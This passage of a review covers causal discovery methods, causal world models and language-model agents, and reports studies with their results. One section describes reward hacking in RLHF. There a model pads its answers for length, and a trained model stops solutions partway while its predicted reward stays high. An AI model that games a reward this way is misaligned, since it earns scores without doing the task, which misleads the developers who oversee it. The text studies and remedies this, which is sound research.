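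The table gives the average error in arrows from earlier to later time steps, adjusted for graph size. An error of 0 is perfect.

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| VarLiNGAM (a LiNGAM for time series) | 0.408 |
| Ordinary regression on past values | 0.424 |
| DYNOTEARS (a NOTEARS for time series) | 0.445 |
| Correlations with past values | 0.582 |
| PCMCI (independence tests) | 0.601 |
| Weighted combination of methods | 0.362 |

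PCMCI did no better than a list of correlations, which does not separate direct causes from other correlates. The best single method barely improved on ordinary regression. All the methods would do worse in practice, where the true graph is unknown, because Stein and colleagues used it to choose the cut-off above which a method's output counts as an arrow. They learned the weights for combining the methods from separate data that violated the same kinds of assumptions, so the combination may help less when other assumptions are violated.

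How far back a method looks for causes can affect its accuracy. VarLiNGAM's error rose from 0.408 to 0.784 when it looked back too few steps, but only to 0.429 when it looked back too many.

### Interventions in place of faithfulness

An agent that can act does not have to infer every arrow from passive records. Researchers have mostly used experiments to orient links that independence tests had already found, but by then a cancelled link is gone. Mazaheri and colleagues reverse the order and use interventions to find the links too:

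1. Set each variable on its own and draw an arrow to every variable that changes. Then add an arrow wherever a path already leads from one variable to another.
2. For each arrow, hold other variables fixed so as to block every indirect path. Set the cause again, and delete the arrow if the effect does not change.

In the cancellation example, setting X changes Z but not Y, and setting Z changes Y. The first step draws X → Z and Z → Y, and adds X → Y because a path connects X to Y. In the second step, the experimenter holds Z fixed and raises X by 1. Y falls by 6, so X → Y stays, and the graph is correct.

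The method allows effects along different paths to cancel, and requires only that intervening on one variable has a visible effect on another when a single arrow connects the two. But it also assumes that there are no hidden common causes, and it needs interventions that take full control of a variable, often of several at once. Intervening on one variable at a time would not show whether X affects Y directly or only through Z.

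Mazaheri and colleagues tested their method on 30 random graphs with ten variables and about 25 arrows. To make cancellation likely, they drew the strength of each arrow from between −0.1 and 0.1. PC and another method that relies on independence tests made 15 to 19 errors. Their method made about 6 when each intervention shifted a variable by five standard deviations of the noise.

The comparison is weaker evidence about cancellation than it seems, because the arrows were weak. An effect of 0.05 is hard to detect in 1,000 passive records even if nothing cancels it. A shift of five standard deviations moves the affected variable by 0.25, which is easy to detect with 1,000 records before and after. Much of the new method's advantage may therefore come from the strength of the interventions, and the advantage largely disappeared when the shift was one standard deviation. The new method could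 also request extra experiments that the other methods did not get.

### The naturalness assumption

Where experiments are impossible, one can replace faithfulness with a weaker assumption about cancellation. Soares, Koukorinis and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption*, do this for one question, the effect of a treatment X on an outcome Y when a hidden U may affect both. They have records of some earlier variables Z, and assume two principles:

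- If Y hardly depends on Z once X is known, then Y and U together hardly depend on Z either. Large differences at one value of U do not happen to offset large differences at another.
- If U hardly depends on Z once X is known, and Z is strongly related to X, then U hardly depends on Z even when X is unknown.

Together, the principles limit how much U can confound the treatment. Under faithfulness, an independence would imply that there is no confounding. Naturalness instead gives a range for the treatment's effect when an association is weak, and the range widens as the association gets stronger.

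The principles do not define how much "hardly" allows. Soares and colleagues learn this from other sites, such as similar hospitals that have both ordinary records and a randomised trial. If large hidden differences have offset each other at those sites, the method allows for more offsetting at the new one. This is better grounded in evidence than a universal rule, but somebody has to judge which sites are similar enough, and without past trials the answer depends on prior opinion.

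The assumption also excludes cases where treatments were chosen to cancel another variable's effect. For example, a doctor who adjusts each dose so that all patients reach the same blood pressure deliberately removes the relation between severity and outcome. Logs from skilled experts or well-trained agents may often contain this kind of cancellation.

### Which wrong arrows change a decision

When PC's assumptions held, it made about as many errors in links as sorting by variance did, 12.4 against 11.2. But PC gave the wrong effect for 40.9 pairs of variables, compared with 8.4 for sorting by variance. Sorting's mistakes tend to matter less because it usually gets the order of causes and effects right.

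Extra arrows are mostly harmless if they follow the true order, although the estimates then need more data. Suppose ten variables have 20 true arrows, and a program draws all 45 arrows that the order allows. It has made 25 errors, but with enough data it estimates the strength of each false arrow as close to zero and calculates the effect of every intervention correctly. Kugler and colleagues therefore also score a learned graph by whether, for each cause and outcome, adjusting for everything upstream of the cause in that graph gives the correct effect. The graph with 25 extra arrows gets a perfect score.

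A reversed arrow can be much worse. In the earlier example of the harmful drug that looks excellent, physicians prescribed it based on patients' hypertension. If a program reverses the arrow from hypertension to the drug, hypertension looks like a side effect, so the agent does not adjust for it and gives everyone the drug. If age also influenced hypertension, prescriptions and survival, reversing the arrow from age to hypertension would do no damage, because the agent would still adjust for both.

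Whether a wrong graph harms an agent can depend on which variables the agent controls. In the cancellation example, PC's graph implies that setting X has no effect on Y. This is true as long as Z can change in response to X, so the error doesn't harm an agent that controls only X. An agent that controls Z misses that raising Z by one unit raises Y by 3. An agent that controls both also misses that raising X by one unit while holding Z fixed lowers Y by 6.

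The harm from a false arrow also depends on the price of acting on it. In the game with the hidden C, the false arrow from X to Y does no harm once setting X costs more than 0.32, because the agent then won't pay to set X whether or not its graph contains the arrow.

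## Learning the variables: world models built from raw observations

Every method in the previous section starts from a table with one column per variable. A robot with a camera receives pixels instead, and a pixel is not a variable in this sense, because it may show a cup in one frame and the wall behind it in the next. Words in a text are not variables either. The agent therefore needs an encoder, a network that turns each observation into a short list of numbers, before it can learn how those numbers affect one another. Causal representation learning tries to make the numbers correspond to the variables that actually cause one another.

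### How a mixed encoding creates false arrows

Suppose two balls roll on separate tracks and never touch. From one time step to the next, their positions A and B become

- A′ = 0.9A + noise
- B′ = 0.5B + noise

where the noise terms are independent and have variance 1. The correct graph has an arrow from each position to its own next value and none between the balls. Now suppose the encoder outputs U = A + B and V = A − B. These numbers contain all the information, since A is half of U + V and B is half of U − V. But they evolve as

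- U′ = 0.7U + 0.2V + noise
- V′ = 0.2U + 0.7V + noise

With unlimited data and perfect tests, a graph-learning program would therefore draw arrows from V to U′ and from U to V′. Anyone who assumes that U and V represent the two balls will conclude that the balls push each other.

The mixing also destroys the separation between mechanisms that makes a causal model useful after a shift. If ball B's track gets rougher and its coefficient drops from 0.5 to 0.3, only one mechanism has changed, but all four coefficients in the equations for U and V change. And an agent that pushes only ball A changes both U and V.

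Prediction error does not reveal the problem, because U and V predict the future exactly as well as A and B. Liu, Huang and Shi (2026), in *I Act Therefore I Am*, measured the difference in a standard world model called PLDM. In one visual control environment, a separate network could reconstruct the true state from PLDM's encoding almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.989. But when they matched each learned number with one true variable, the average correlation was only 0.485. (If A and B had equal variance, U and V would score 0.71.)

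### Factored transition models

Once the agent has suitable variables, it can learn a factored transition model, in which each next-step variable depends only on its own parents:

p(s′ | s, a) = ∏ p(sⱼ′ | parents of sⱼ′).

Each variable's parents are a learned subset of the present variables s and the action a. A dense model predicts every variable from all of them. *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot in a room with two doors and a clock. A dense model uses the clock to predict whether door A will open, so its prediction can be wrong at a time of day absent from its training data.

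Their method, causal dynamics learning, finds the parents as follows:

1. For each next-step variable, build one network. It turns every present variable and the action into separate feature vectors, takes the largest value at each position across those vectors, and predicts the next value from the result. Setting a vector to minus infinity removes that input, so the same network can make predictions with any set of inputs.
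2. Train the network with all inputs, with one randomly chosen input missing, and with only the parents found so far.
3. On held-out data, estimate the conditional mutual information between each input sᵢ and the next-step variable. This is the average of log[ p(sⱼ′ | all inputs) / p(sⱼ′ | all inputs except sᵢ) ], and it measures how much sᵢ adds once everything else is known.
4. Draw an arrow from sᵢ to sⱼ′ if the estimate exceeds a threshold.
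5. In harder environments, collect the data with an agent that earns reward wherever the network with all inputs predicts better than the one with only the parents, since that suggests a missing arrow.

Afterwards, the program drops every variable, such as the clock, that the action cannot influence and that does not influence anything the action can change. The agent then plans with the remaining variables.

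As in Yu and colleagues' method for explaining decisions, one test per pair of variables is enough. Wang and colleagues prove that the test is correct if faithfulness holds, the agent observes the full state, no variable affects another within a single time step, and no variable duplicates another. The last condition is easy to break. If the state lists the same position in two units, neither copy adds information once the other is known, so the test deletes both.

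The proof also takes the variables as given. The measure for an arrow from B to A′ is zero for the two balls, but in the mixed encoding the measure for an arrow from V to U′ is about 0.04, and more data would only make that estimate more certain.

Wang and colleagues tested the method in two simulations. In one, changing the colour of an object changes the colours of others according to a hidden graph. In the other, a robot arm handles a cube on a table while three markers it cannot touch move at random. The method got at least 99% of the possible arrows right in the first simulation. In the second, it got 90.2% of the 552 possible arrows right and about 54 wrong.

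In familiar states, dense models predicted about as well as the causal model. When the researchers moved markers or objects to positions outside the training range, the dense models' accuracy dropped by 60% to 90% in some of the complex environments, while the causal model's accuracy barely changed. This is good evidence that the dense models used irrelevant inputs. However, the shift affected only variables that don't influence the predicted ones, which is the case where a model that ignores them is safest. The program also received the true positions, so it did not have to learn any variables.

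### Dependencies that hold only in some states

Two billiard balls affect each other only when they touch. A single causal graph for the whole game must link every pair that could collide, so it links nearly all of them. A local causal graph contains only the links that are active in the current state.

Lei, Schölkopf and Posner (2024), in *SPARTAN*, learn such graphs with a transformer, a network in which each object's representation gathers information from the others through attention weights. Ordinary attention weights are never exactly zero, so a little information can flow between any two objects. SPARTAN instead draws each link as 0 or 1, with a probability that depends on the current states of both objects. Information can also reach an object indirectly, through a third object in an earlier layer. The program therefore multiplies the link matrices of all L layers,

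Ā = (A_L + I) … (A₂ + I)(A₁ + I),

where I is the identity matrix. Each entry of Ā counts the routes from one object to another, and an entry of zero means that there is no arrow. Training then solves

minimise the expected number of routes, subject to prediction error ≤ τ,

with τ set to the error of a fully connected model. The network can therefore cut links only as long as its predictions stay about as good as they would be with all of them.

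The table compares SPARTAN with an ordinary transformer and a model that learns one fixed graph. The tests used Pong with altered physics, a physics game called CREATE, and recordings of real traffic. Each cell gives the prediction error, followed by the average number of wrong links.

| Test | SPARTAN | Transformer | One fixed graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 8.60 / 1.51 | 8.83 / 6.37 | 11.36 / 5.42 |
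| CREATE | 246.6 / 1.17 | 265.5 / 6.29 | 277.4 / 8.77 |
| Traffic | 0.52 / 6.84 | 0.51 / 10.6 | – |

The transformer predicted almost as well as SPARTAN, but its graph was much worse, even though the researchers used the true graph to choose the best cut-off for its links. For traffic, the "true" graph came from people's judgements, which Lei and colleagues call subjective. The false links mattered when the researchers removed objects that were irrelevant at that moment. The transformer's error then changed by 1,140% in Pong and 138% in CREATE. The fixed graph was good enough in Pong, where the links hardly change. In CREATE, its error changed by 74%, and SPARTAN was the most robust.

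SPARTAN also adapted to new physics from only five recorded sequences. It was trained on several versions of each game, which were labelled by version but not by which objects behaved differently. It learned a code for each version, and the penalty on routes limited how many objects the code could affect. To adapt to a new version, it fitted only a new code and kept the network fixed. Lei and colleagues expect this to fail if an object does something entirely new, such as teleporting, because no code may describe it.

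SPARTAN's sparse graphs are not proven to be correct, and in the two games the researchers separated the objects using correct outlines from the simulator. In *Do-JEPA*, Resani and Shi (2026) show how sparsity can go wrong. They simulated four objects in a ring, where a push on one object spreads to the next, along with three nuisance variables that correlated strongly with the action during training. A sparse model had to choose the one variable that the action affects directly, and it chose a nuisance variable in every test. The sparsity penalty limited the number of arrows but did not favour the correct one.

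To supply the missing information, Resani and Shi ran the simulator twice from the same saved state with the same noise, once with the action and once without. Whatever differs immediately afterwards must be the action's direct target, so they used it as a training label. A model trained with these labels found the right object in 99.95% of tests, although they also changed a setting that affects how sharply the model chooses.

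### Why observation alone does not fix the variables

Suppose an agent sees single snapshots in which A and B are independent Gaussian variables with variance 1. Then (A + B)/√2 and (A − B)/√2 are also independent Gaussian variables with variance 1. A model built on either pair can produce exactly the same images, so the variables are not identifiable from the images. If images depend non-linearly on the variables, similar ambiguities arise for other distributions too.

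Watching the balls move can rule out U and V if we assume that the balls do not affect each other, because U and V each help predict the other's next value. But this works only because the coefficients 0.9 and 0.5 differ. If both were 0.9, U and V would also evolve separately, and with Gaussian noise, no recording of the balls' undisturbed motion would show which pair is right.

Some recent world models, called joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), predict the encoding of the next observation instead of its pixels. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) studies a version trained to make the encodings of successive observations as similar as possible and to make the encodings overall follow a Gaussian distribution with independent coordinates. Without the second goal, the encoder could meet the first by giving every observation the same encoding.

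They assume that each true variable is Gaussian and changes as

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) × noise,

with the same ρ for all variables. Under these assumptions, they prove that the best encoding is the list of true variables up to a rotation or reflection. The proof rests on how quickly different functions of z lose their correlation over time. At ρ = 0.9, a linear function has a correlation of 0.9 with its next value, a purely quadratic one 0.81 and a purely cubic one 0.73. Any non-linear distortion therefore makes successive encodings less similar. They also prove that among worlds with independent variables and additive noise, only Gaussian ones have this guarantee.

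A rotation is the kind of mixing that turned A and B into U and V. It does no harm if the agent plans by the distance to a goal, because it leaves all distances unchanged. Klindt and colleagues prove that the best plans are then the same. But a rotation matters for a causal graph, because a push on one ball would still appear as a change in several variables.

They tested the theory on images of a simulated arm with two joints. When they drew the joint angles from a Gaussian distribution, a linear function of the true angles explained up to 95% of the variation in the encoding. When the images came instead from 10,000 episodes of an agent trained by reinforcement learning to reach targets, a linear function never explained more than 50%. When the paired frames were close together, the encoding captured much of one joint's angle and almost nothing of the other's. Plans made with this encoding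 also took longer paths. As with policy confounding, an agent that heads straight for its goal sees only a narrow range of situations.

However, the agent's data violated several assumptions. The angles were not Gaussian, one joint's angle changed faster than the other's, and the joints' limits caused jumps. The experiment therefore does not show how much of the failure came from pursuing a goal. The loss was partial, because at the best spacing between frames one could still estimate each angle from the encoding with an R² of about 0.8. The successful data came from setting the arm's pose at random, not from an agent that explored. Klindt and colleagues recommend exploration that resembles a random walk in all directions, which may be hard to achieve on a real robot.

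### What varied actions add

Actions can distinguish variables that look interchangeable when nobody disturbs them. Suppose both balls have a coefficient of 0.9, and one action shakes ball A's track, raising the variance of A's noise from 1 to 4. The noise in U′ is the sum of the two balls' noises and the noise in V′ is their difference, so the covariance between the noises in U′ and V′ rises from 0 to 4 − 1 = 3. A factored model requires independent noises, so it still fits A and B but can no longer fit U and V.

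Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this. For d variables, 2d + 1 actions are enough if they change the variables' mechanisms in sufficiently different ways and each observation determines the full state. Each learned number then corresponds to exactly one true variable, although the order and scale of the variables remain unknown. The theorem covers non-Gaussian variables and images that depend non-linearly on the variables, but an agent that doesn't yet know the variables cannot easily check whether its actions vary enough.

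In their simulations, the average correlation between matched variables rose from 0.857 with five actions to 0.959 with fifty. The correlation fell to 0.531 as they hid more of each observation. Recovering the variables did not guarantee a correct graph. Even with correlations of about 0.96, the learned arrows had an F1 score of only about 0.70, where 1 means no missing or false arrows.

They also trained models on videos of three types of robot and tested them on two other types. Their model's predictions 20 steps ahead still had an R² above 0.90, while those of two ordinary JEPA models got much worse. But each model predicted its own encoding of the later images, not the robot's true position, so the scores are only partly comparable.

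Sparsity may also provide identifiability. *Disentangling Dynamical Systems* (2026) applies SPARTAN's penalty to the links between a system's hidden parameters and its components, in order to learn those parameters.

### Causal and ordinary world models on equal terms

Ordinary world models are still fragile. In *stable-worldmodel* (2026), mild changes to features such as colour, shape or background sharply reduced most models' success at planning. In one task, prediction errors for successful and failed plans largely overlapped, so a low error was a poor sign that a plan would work. *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models* (2026) attributes such fragility to variables that mix several causes, and reports better generalisation after adding a module that connects the variables in a causal graph. Finding the source of such a gain requires comparing two models given the same data.

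Resani and Shi made such a comparison with their paired simulations. The control model was trained on both runs of each pair as ordinary examples, while theirs also learned to predict the difference between the two. Learning the difference reduced the error in predicting an action's effect by 28.4% in one world model trained from pixels, and by about 20% in a set of robot tasks after changes in the physics. Models trained this way from scratch predicted ordinary outcomes less accurately, but fine-tuning an existing model avoided this problem. The method needs a simulator that can return to exactly the same state, so a robot could not collect these pairs in the real world.

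*Causal-JEPA* (Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to infer the motion of hidden objects from the other objects. On questions about what would have happened in videos of colliding objects, accuracy rose from 47.7% without hiding to 68.8% with four objects hidden, using the same architecture. Hiding only one object raised accuracy by two points. Nam and colleagues use "causal" to mean dependencies that stay stable when objects are hidden, and say that this does not imply identifiability. Hiding an object does not change what happens in the video, so it cannot separate causes from other correlates. For example, hiding the ball in Pong during training would teach the model to infer the ball's position from the opponent's paddle.

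*Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* also explains why models without a graph can match causal ones. The researchers replaced a share σ of the expert agents' policy with random behaviour while recording demonstrations. Higher σ made the learned graphs more accurate and, in a navigation task, reduced prediction errors under unfamiliar behaviour up to a hundredfold. Across 1,240 trained models, those with better graphs predicted better after a shift, but this relationship disappeared among models trained at the same σ, because the random actions had improved both the graphs and the predictions. Adding demonstrations without more randomness made little difference, and models with a corrupted graph did worse than models with no graph.

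Randomising requires many recordings when there are many agents. The error bound is proportional to 1/√(Nσⁿ), where N is the number of recordings and n the number of agents. At σ = 0.1, keeping the same bound with four agents instead of two requires a hundred times as many recordings. Very high σ also made some transfer worse.

Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026), in *CausalNav*, compared ten methods on two balancing tasks with the same training budget and the same supervised variables. Their causal model's graph had an average F1 score of 0.59, and training runs with better graphs did not show larger gains in control. But the system used the causal model's recommendation only when it matched the action the policy already preferred, and in the tests the agent always took the preferred action. The graph therefore could not have changed any of the agent's choices, so the lack of correlation is little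 evidence about the value of causal structure. In earlier trials on one of the tasks, Zhang and colleagues gave the planner more influence over the agent, and the score fell by 34 to 54 points. The planner considered only three simple sequences for each first action, so the planning may have caused the drop, rather than the graph.

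## Language-model agents: false cues in tool use, reward and causal reasoning

An agent built on a large language model, a network trained to continue text, receives its task in words. The words may name the relevant variables, so the agent doesn't have to find them in pixels. But a prompt also contains labels and formatting that are irrelevant to the task, and during training the agent can learn to base its actions on them.

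### A tag that sets off web searches

Many language-model agents can call tools, such as web search or a Python interpreter. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained such an agent by reinforcement learning on 500 factual questions, where search usually helps, and 500 mathematical problems, where Python is more useful. The agent received a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. In each experiment, they added one irrelevant tag to every question of one kind, such as a made-up web index number before each factual question.

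The relevant path in the causal graph is

tag ← kind of question → useful tool.

In training, the tag therefore predicts the useful tool, although adding it to a question does not change which tool the question needs. Yang and colleagues tested whether the agent relied on the tag by giving it the same mathematical problems with and without the tag. The table shows how often the agent searched the web in each case. DeepMath is the source of the training problems, and GSM8K is a set of easier school problems that the agent did not train on.

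| Tag on factual questions in training | DeepMath, with and without tag | GSM8K, with and without tag |
|---|---|---|
| Web index number | 22.6%, 2.7% | 40.1%, 0.9% |
| Instruction on marking the final answer | 23.4%, 1.7% | 9.5%, 0.0% |
| Reference label | 9.5%, 1.8% | 21.3%, 1.2% |

The largest effect was on GSM8K, where the web index number added 39.2 percentage points. The index number added only 1.4 points for an agent trained without tags.

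This is hard to detect from final answers. On GSM8K, the agent was right 83.0% of the time with the web index number and 84.4% without it, because an agent can run an unneeded search, ignore the results and still solve the problem. The training reward depended only on the final answer, so an unneeded search did not lower the reward. Accuracy can also change for other reasons. The instruction on marking the final answer lowered GSM8K accuracy from 93.4% to 81.6%, which seems too large a drop for the extra searches to explain.

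Tags that suggest programming, such as the header of a Python notebook, had no comparable effect when the researchers attached them to the mathematical problems. They raised the use of Python on factual questions by at most 5.2 points, and agents trained without tags showed differences about as large. The agent also learned more about one tool than the other. Over 30 training steps, its accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but stayed between 45% and 50% on mathematics.

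Yang and colleagues swapped the tags to check whether their wording explained the difference. Search-like tags on mathematical problems still produced no habit of using Python, and programming tags on factual questions raised searches by at most 3.5 points. A strong habit therefore required both a tool the agent had learned to use well and a tag whose meaning suited that tool. The likely reason is that reward strengthens whatever preceded a successful action, so the agent does not learn to link a tag with a tool that brings no improvement. Yang and colleagues suggest that agents may become more vulnerable to false cues as they become more capable. The evidence for this is limited, because the study compared only one tool that the agent mastered with one that it did not, using a single small model (7 billion parameters) and one training run per condition.

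The habit also depended on how reliable the tag was. The answer-marking instruction added 21.7 points to the search rate on DeepMath when all of the tagged training questions were factual, 11.7 points when 80% were, and nothing when 70% were. In CoinRun, by contrast, moving the coin in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the agents' reliance on its position.

As a remedy, Yang and colleagues had another language model judge each tool call during training. They subtracted 0.5 from the reward whenever a competent model could have answered without the tool, so two unneeded calls cancelled the reward for a correct answer. Searches on mathematical problems then fell to between 0% and 0.3%, with or without a tag, and accuracy did not fall. But they show these results only for mathematical problems, where the agent never needs to search, so an agent that had stopped searching altogether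 would do equally well.

### Length as a stand-in for quality

Many tasks have no answer key to supply the reward. Developers then ask people which of two answers they prefer, train a reward model to predict these choices, and train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the usual model of people's choices is

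P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Thorough answers tend to be both better and longer, so length can correlate with preference even if nobody cares about length. Suppose the longer answer wins 80% of the comparisons. A reward model that measures only length fits these data best by scoring the longer answer ln 4 ≈ 1.39 higher, and it predicts 80% of the choices correctly. But the language model controls the length of its answers. Padding an answer is an intervention on length, and it raises the score by 1.39 without improving the answer. Earning a high score without behaving better is called reward hacking.

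Many remedies require developers to name the misleading feature in advance. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, present a method called CausalRM that does not. It works as follows:

1. A language model turns the question and answer into one long list of numbers, h.
2. An encoder compresses h into two shorter lists, z_c with 128 numbers and z_n with 512. The first should hold the causes of people's preferences, and the second everything else.
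3. The reward model computes its score from z_c alone.
4. A second predictor tries to guess people's preferences from z_n. Training changes the encoder in whatever direction makes these guesses worse, so that z_n loses any information about preferences.
5. A decoder reconstructs h from both lists, which discourages the encoder from simply discarding information.

The encoder and the reward model minimise

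preference error + 0.001 × (information in z_c + information in z_n + reconstruction error) − 0.05 × second predictor's error,

while the second predictor minimises its own error. The information terms measure how far each list departs from random noise.

CausalRM predicted human preferences slightly better than the best of three alternatives. On mathematical solutions of a familiar kind, its accuracy was 70.1% against 68.3%, and on unfamiliar ones it was 85.6% against 83.0%. The gains in dialogue were between one and two points. Its average score hardly changed with the length of a correct solution, while the other reward models clearly favoured shorter ones. (So length can mislead in either direction.)

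In a second test, Yang and colleagues planted a false cue by adding the same polite opening phrase to 80% of the preferred answers in the training data and 20% of the rejected ones. If they added it to each answer independently, the answer with the phrase was the preferred one in 94% of the pairs where only one answer had it. In the test data, 30% of both kinds of answer had the phrase, so it no longer predicted which answer was preferred. Training on the altered data instead of the unaltered data lowered accuracy on familiar dialogue by 11.4 points for an ordinary reward model and by 1.7 points for CausalRM.

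The researchers also trained language models on the scores. On familiar mathematics, the model trained with CausalRM reached 74.0% accuracy, compared with 72.5% for the best alternative and 66.9% before this training. The model trained with another reward model fell to 48.0% accuracy while its predicted reward stayed high. It had begun to stop partway through solutions or omit the required format for the final answer.

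It is less clear that CausalRM separates causes from correlates. Length predicts preference in the training data, so step 4 pushes information about length out of z_n. The decoder still needs that information, so it has to go into z_c, the list that determines the score. The limit on the information in z_c pushes the other way, but it favours strong predictors over weak ones, whether or not they are causes. On familiar dialogue with the planted phrase, removing this limit alone lowered accuracy only from 70.6% to 70.1%, while removing the limits on both lists lowered it to 46.0%. The method made the reward more robust to the two cues tested, but the preference data do not identify which features are causes.

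In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) add that information from outside by asking a language model which qualities matter in an answer, such as accuracy or relevance. In their method, Crome, the language model then rewrites answers to make one quality better or worse, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version. A rewrite may also change the length, so Crome places pairs of answers under an unrelated question and labels them as a tie, since neither is useful there. This teaches the reward model to ignore the remaining differences between them.

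Crome improved average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, by up to 5.4 points, and accuracy on safety questions by up to 13.2 points. But the rewrites only approximate interventions on a single quality. And if the language model that chooses the qualities chooses wrongly, training with Crome will build the same error into the reward model.

### Correct answers from a wrong causal model

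Suppose a language model reasons that a drug works because patients who took it recovered more often. If the drug does work, the answer is correct and earns full reward, although the reasoning ignores why those patients took the drug. In *Epistemic Regret Minimization*, Chang and Geng (2026) call the result reward entrenchment: each success reinforces the faulty causal model until conditions change and the answers turn out wrong. (They abbreviate the name of their method, epistemic regret minimization, to ERM. In machine learning, these letters usually stand for empirical risk minimisation, the ordinary practice of minimising average error on the training data.)

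They prove a result about the first section's worked example, where a hidden C affects both X and Y and X has no effect on Y. If a learner's reward depends only on the observed values of X and Y, the learner has no reason to reject an arrow from X to Y, because a direct effect could produce the same correlation. A learner that also records what happens when it sets X itself can reject the arrow.

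Chang and Geng simulated both learners over 500 episodes. The learner that used only outcomes became 99% confident in the false arrow. The other learner's confidence in it fell to 1% within about 50 episodes, and its total regret was 9, compared with 349 for the first. The theorem and the simulation mainly confirm the value of experiments, because the better learner had interventional data that the other lacked. They do not show that criticising an agent's reasoning could replace such data.

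The experiments with language models tested criticism separately, using 1,360 written scenarios in which the correlation suggests the wrong answer. Chang and Geng first collected the scenarios that each model got wrong, then either asked it "Are you sure?" or criticised its causal reasoning, for instance by naming a confounder it had overlooked.

| Model | Wrong at first | Corrected after "Are you sure?" | Corrected after causal criticism |
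|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 12.5% | 31.4% | 90.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.7% | 24.5% | 77.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 17.3% | 91.4% | 93.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.1% | 89.8% | 92.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.7% | 90.2% | 96.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0.9% | 100% | 83.3% |

The large differences occur only in the first two rows. The last row is based on 12 errors, so it provides little evidence. For the other three models, a simple question was nearly enough, perhaps because the test contains only mistakes, so a model that changes its answers when questioned will correct most of them.

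The comparison also gives the criticism an advantage, because Chang and Geng wrote it with help from the benchmark's explanations and it told the model that its answer was wrong, which "Are you sure?" does not. In further tests, models that were told they were wrong abandoned 10% to 31% of their correct answers. Criticism from a judge that did not know the answers, and did not say that the model was wrong, caused no reversals of correct answers in about 300 tests, but it corrected only 55.9% of GPT-4 Turbo's errors.

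A further test of whether the causal content mattered compared the criticism with a version of equal length that used no causal terms. On a larger set of errors, GPT-4 Turbo corrected 58.7% with the causal version and 52.8% with the non-causal one. GPT-5.2 corrected 69.9% with the causal version and 74.5% with the non-causal one, a difference that may be due to chance. For the newer model, any detailed criticism seems to have worked about as well as the causal version.

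However, criticism worded with authority made the weaker GPT-3.5 and Gemini models worse overall, so Chang and Geng propose sending such cases to another model or to a person.

None of these experiments retrained a language model. Only the simulation used criticism to improve a policy, and that step may be hard to reproduce with real models. In one experiment, GPT-4o received a single round of criticism from a judge without access to the answers. The judge found that GPT-4o had confused correlation with causation in 10.3% of cases, compared with 60.3% under a deliberately faulty version of the procedure, but accuracy differed by only 7.7 points. Some of the improvement may therefore have been in wording that the judge scored well, and a model trained on the judge's scores could learn to produce such wording. A model's written reasoning also may not match the computation that produced its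 answer.

### Finding a causal rule by experiment

An agent that can run experiments can test causes directly instead of relying on correlations or criticism. Psychologists study this ability with the blicket detector, a machine that switches on when certain objects are placed on it. The rule may require any one of these objects or all of them. According to *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026), language-model agents tested in 2025 reliably found "any" rules but failed on "all" rules, a bias that adults share.

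In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) let six language models and 102 adults choose their own tests on a machine with four objects. To succeed, each participant had to identify both the right objects and the right rule.

| | All needed | Any suffices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 | 19 of 24 |
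| DeepSeek Reasoner | 8 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Adults | 34 of 51 | 48 of 51 |

The "all" rule is harder because no object switches the machine on by itself. If A and B together then switch it on, that test alone does not show whether both were needed. Samiei and colleagues emphasise that even strong models did worse than the best people, but they defined "best" as making no mistakes. GPT-5 did considerably better than the average adult on the "all" rule, so the bias found in 2025 is not a fixed limit of language models.

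A correct answer is weaker evidence that an agent understands a system when the system has more variables. In *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 solved 92% of prediction tasks in systems with six variables, but the causal graphs it proposed had an F1 score of only 0.471. In this test it could only observe the system, so the data may not have determined every arrow, but it could still have reported that some were undetermined. The paper also identifies stopping too early as a major weakness of such agents, and finds that having them check their conclusions against the evidence helps.

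*Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models a budget for buying records and experiments. Each model had to name the direct causes of an outcome Y among variables with meaningless names. A controlled experiment, which changes one variable while holding all the others fixed, can distinguish direct causes from indirect ones.

Of six models tested on the same 15 systems, only two ran about ten controlled experiments per system without being told to, while the others ran at most one. GPT-6 Astra, which ran them unprompted, identified exactly the right causes every time. The two weakest models gathered enough experimental evidence to confirm or rule out only 2% and 5% of the possible causes, yet they named exactly the right set in 13% and 33% of the systems, so scoring only the final answers would overstate what they had discovered.

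Much of the study concerns one older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. When Liu and colleagues gave it the results of controlled experiments, it found the right causes in 14 of 15 systems, but it succeeded in only 9 when the experiments left the other variables free to vary. It could interpret good evidence, but often did not notice when the experiments had measured something other than what it needed to know.

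Increasing the budget 125-fold raised the success rate from 17% to 78%. Even at the larger budget, only 15% of attempts included a controlled experiment. The agents tested more variables, and their typical error changed from not testing a variable to testing it without holding the others fixed. Written instructions got three models to run 2.7 to 4.5 controlled experiments per attempt, but their success rates of 87%, 73% and 40% remained below GPT-6 Astra's.

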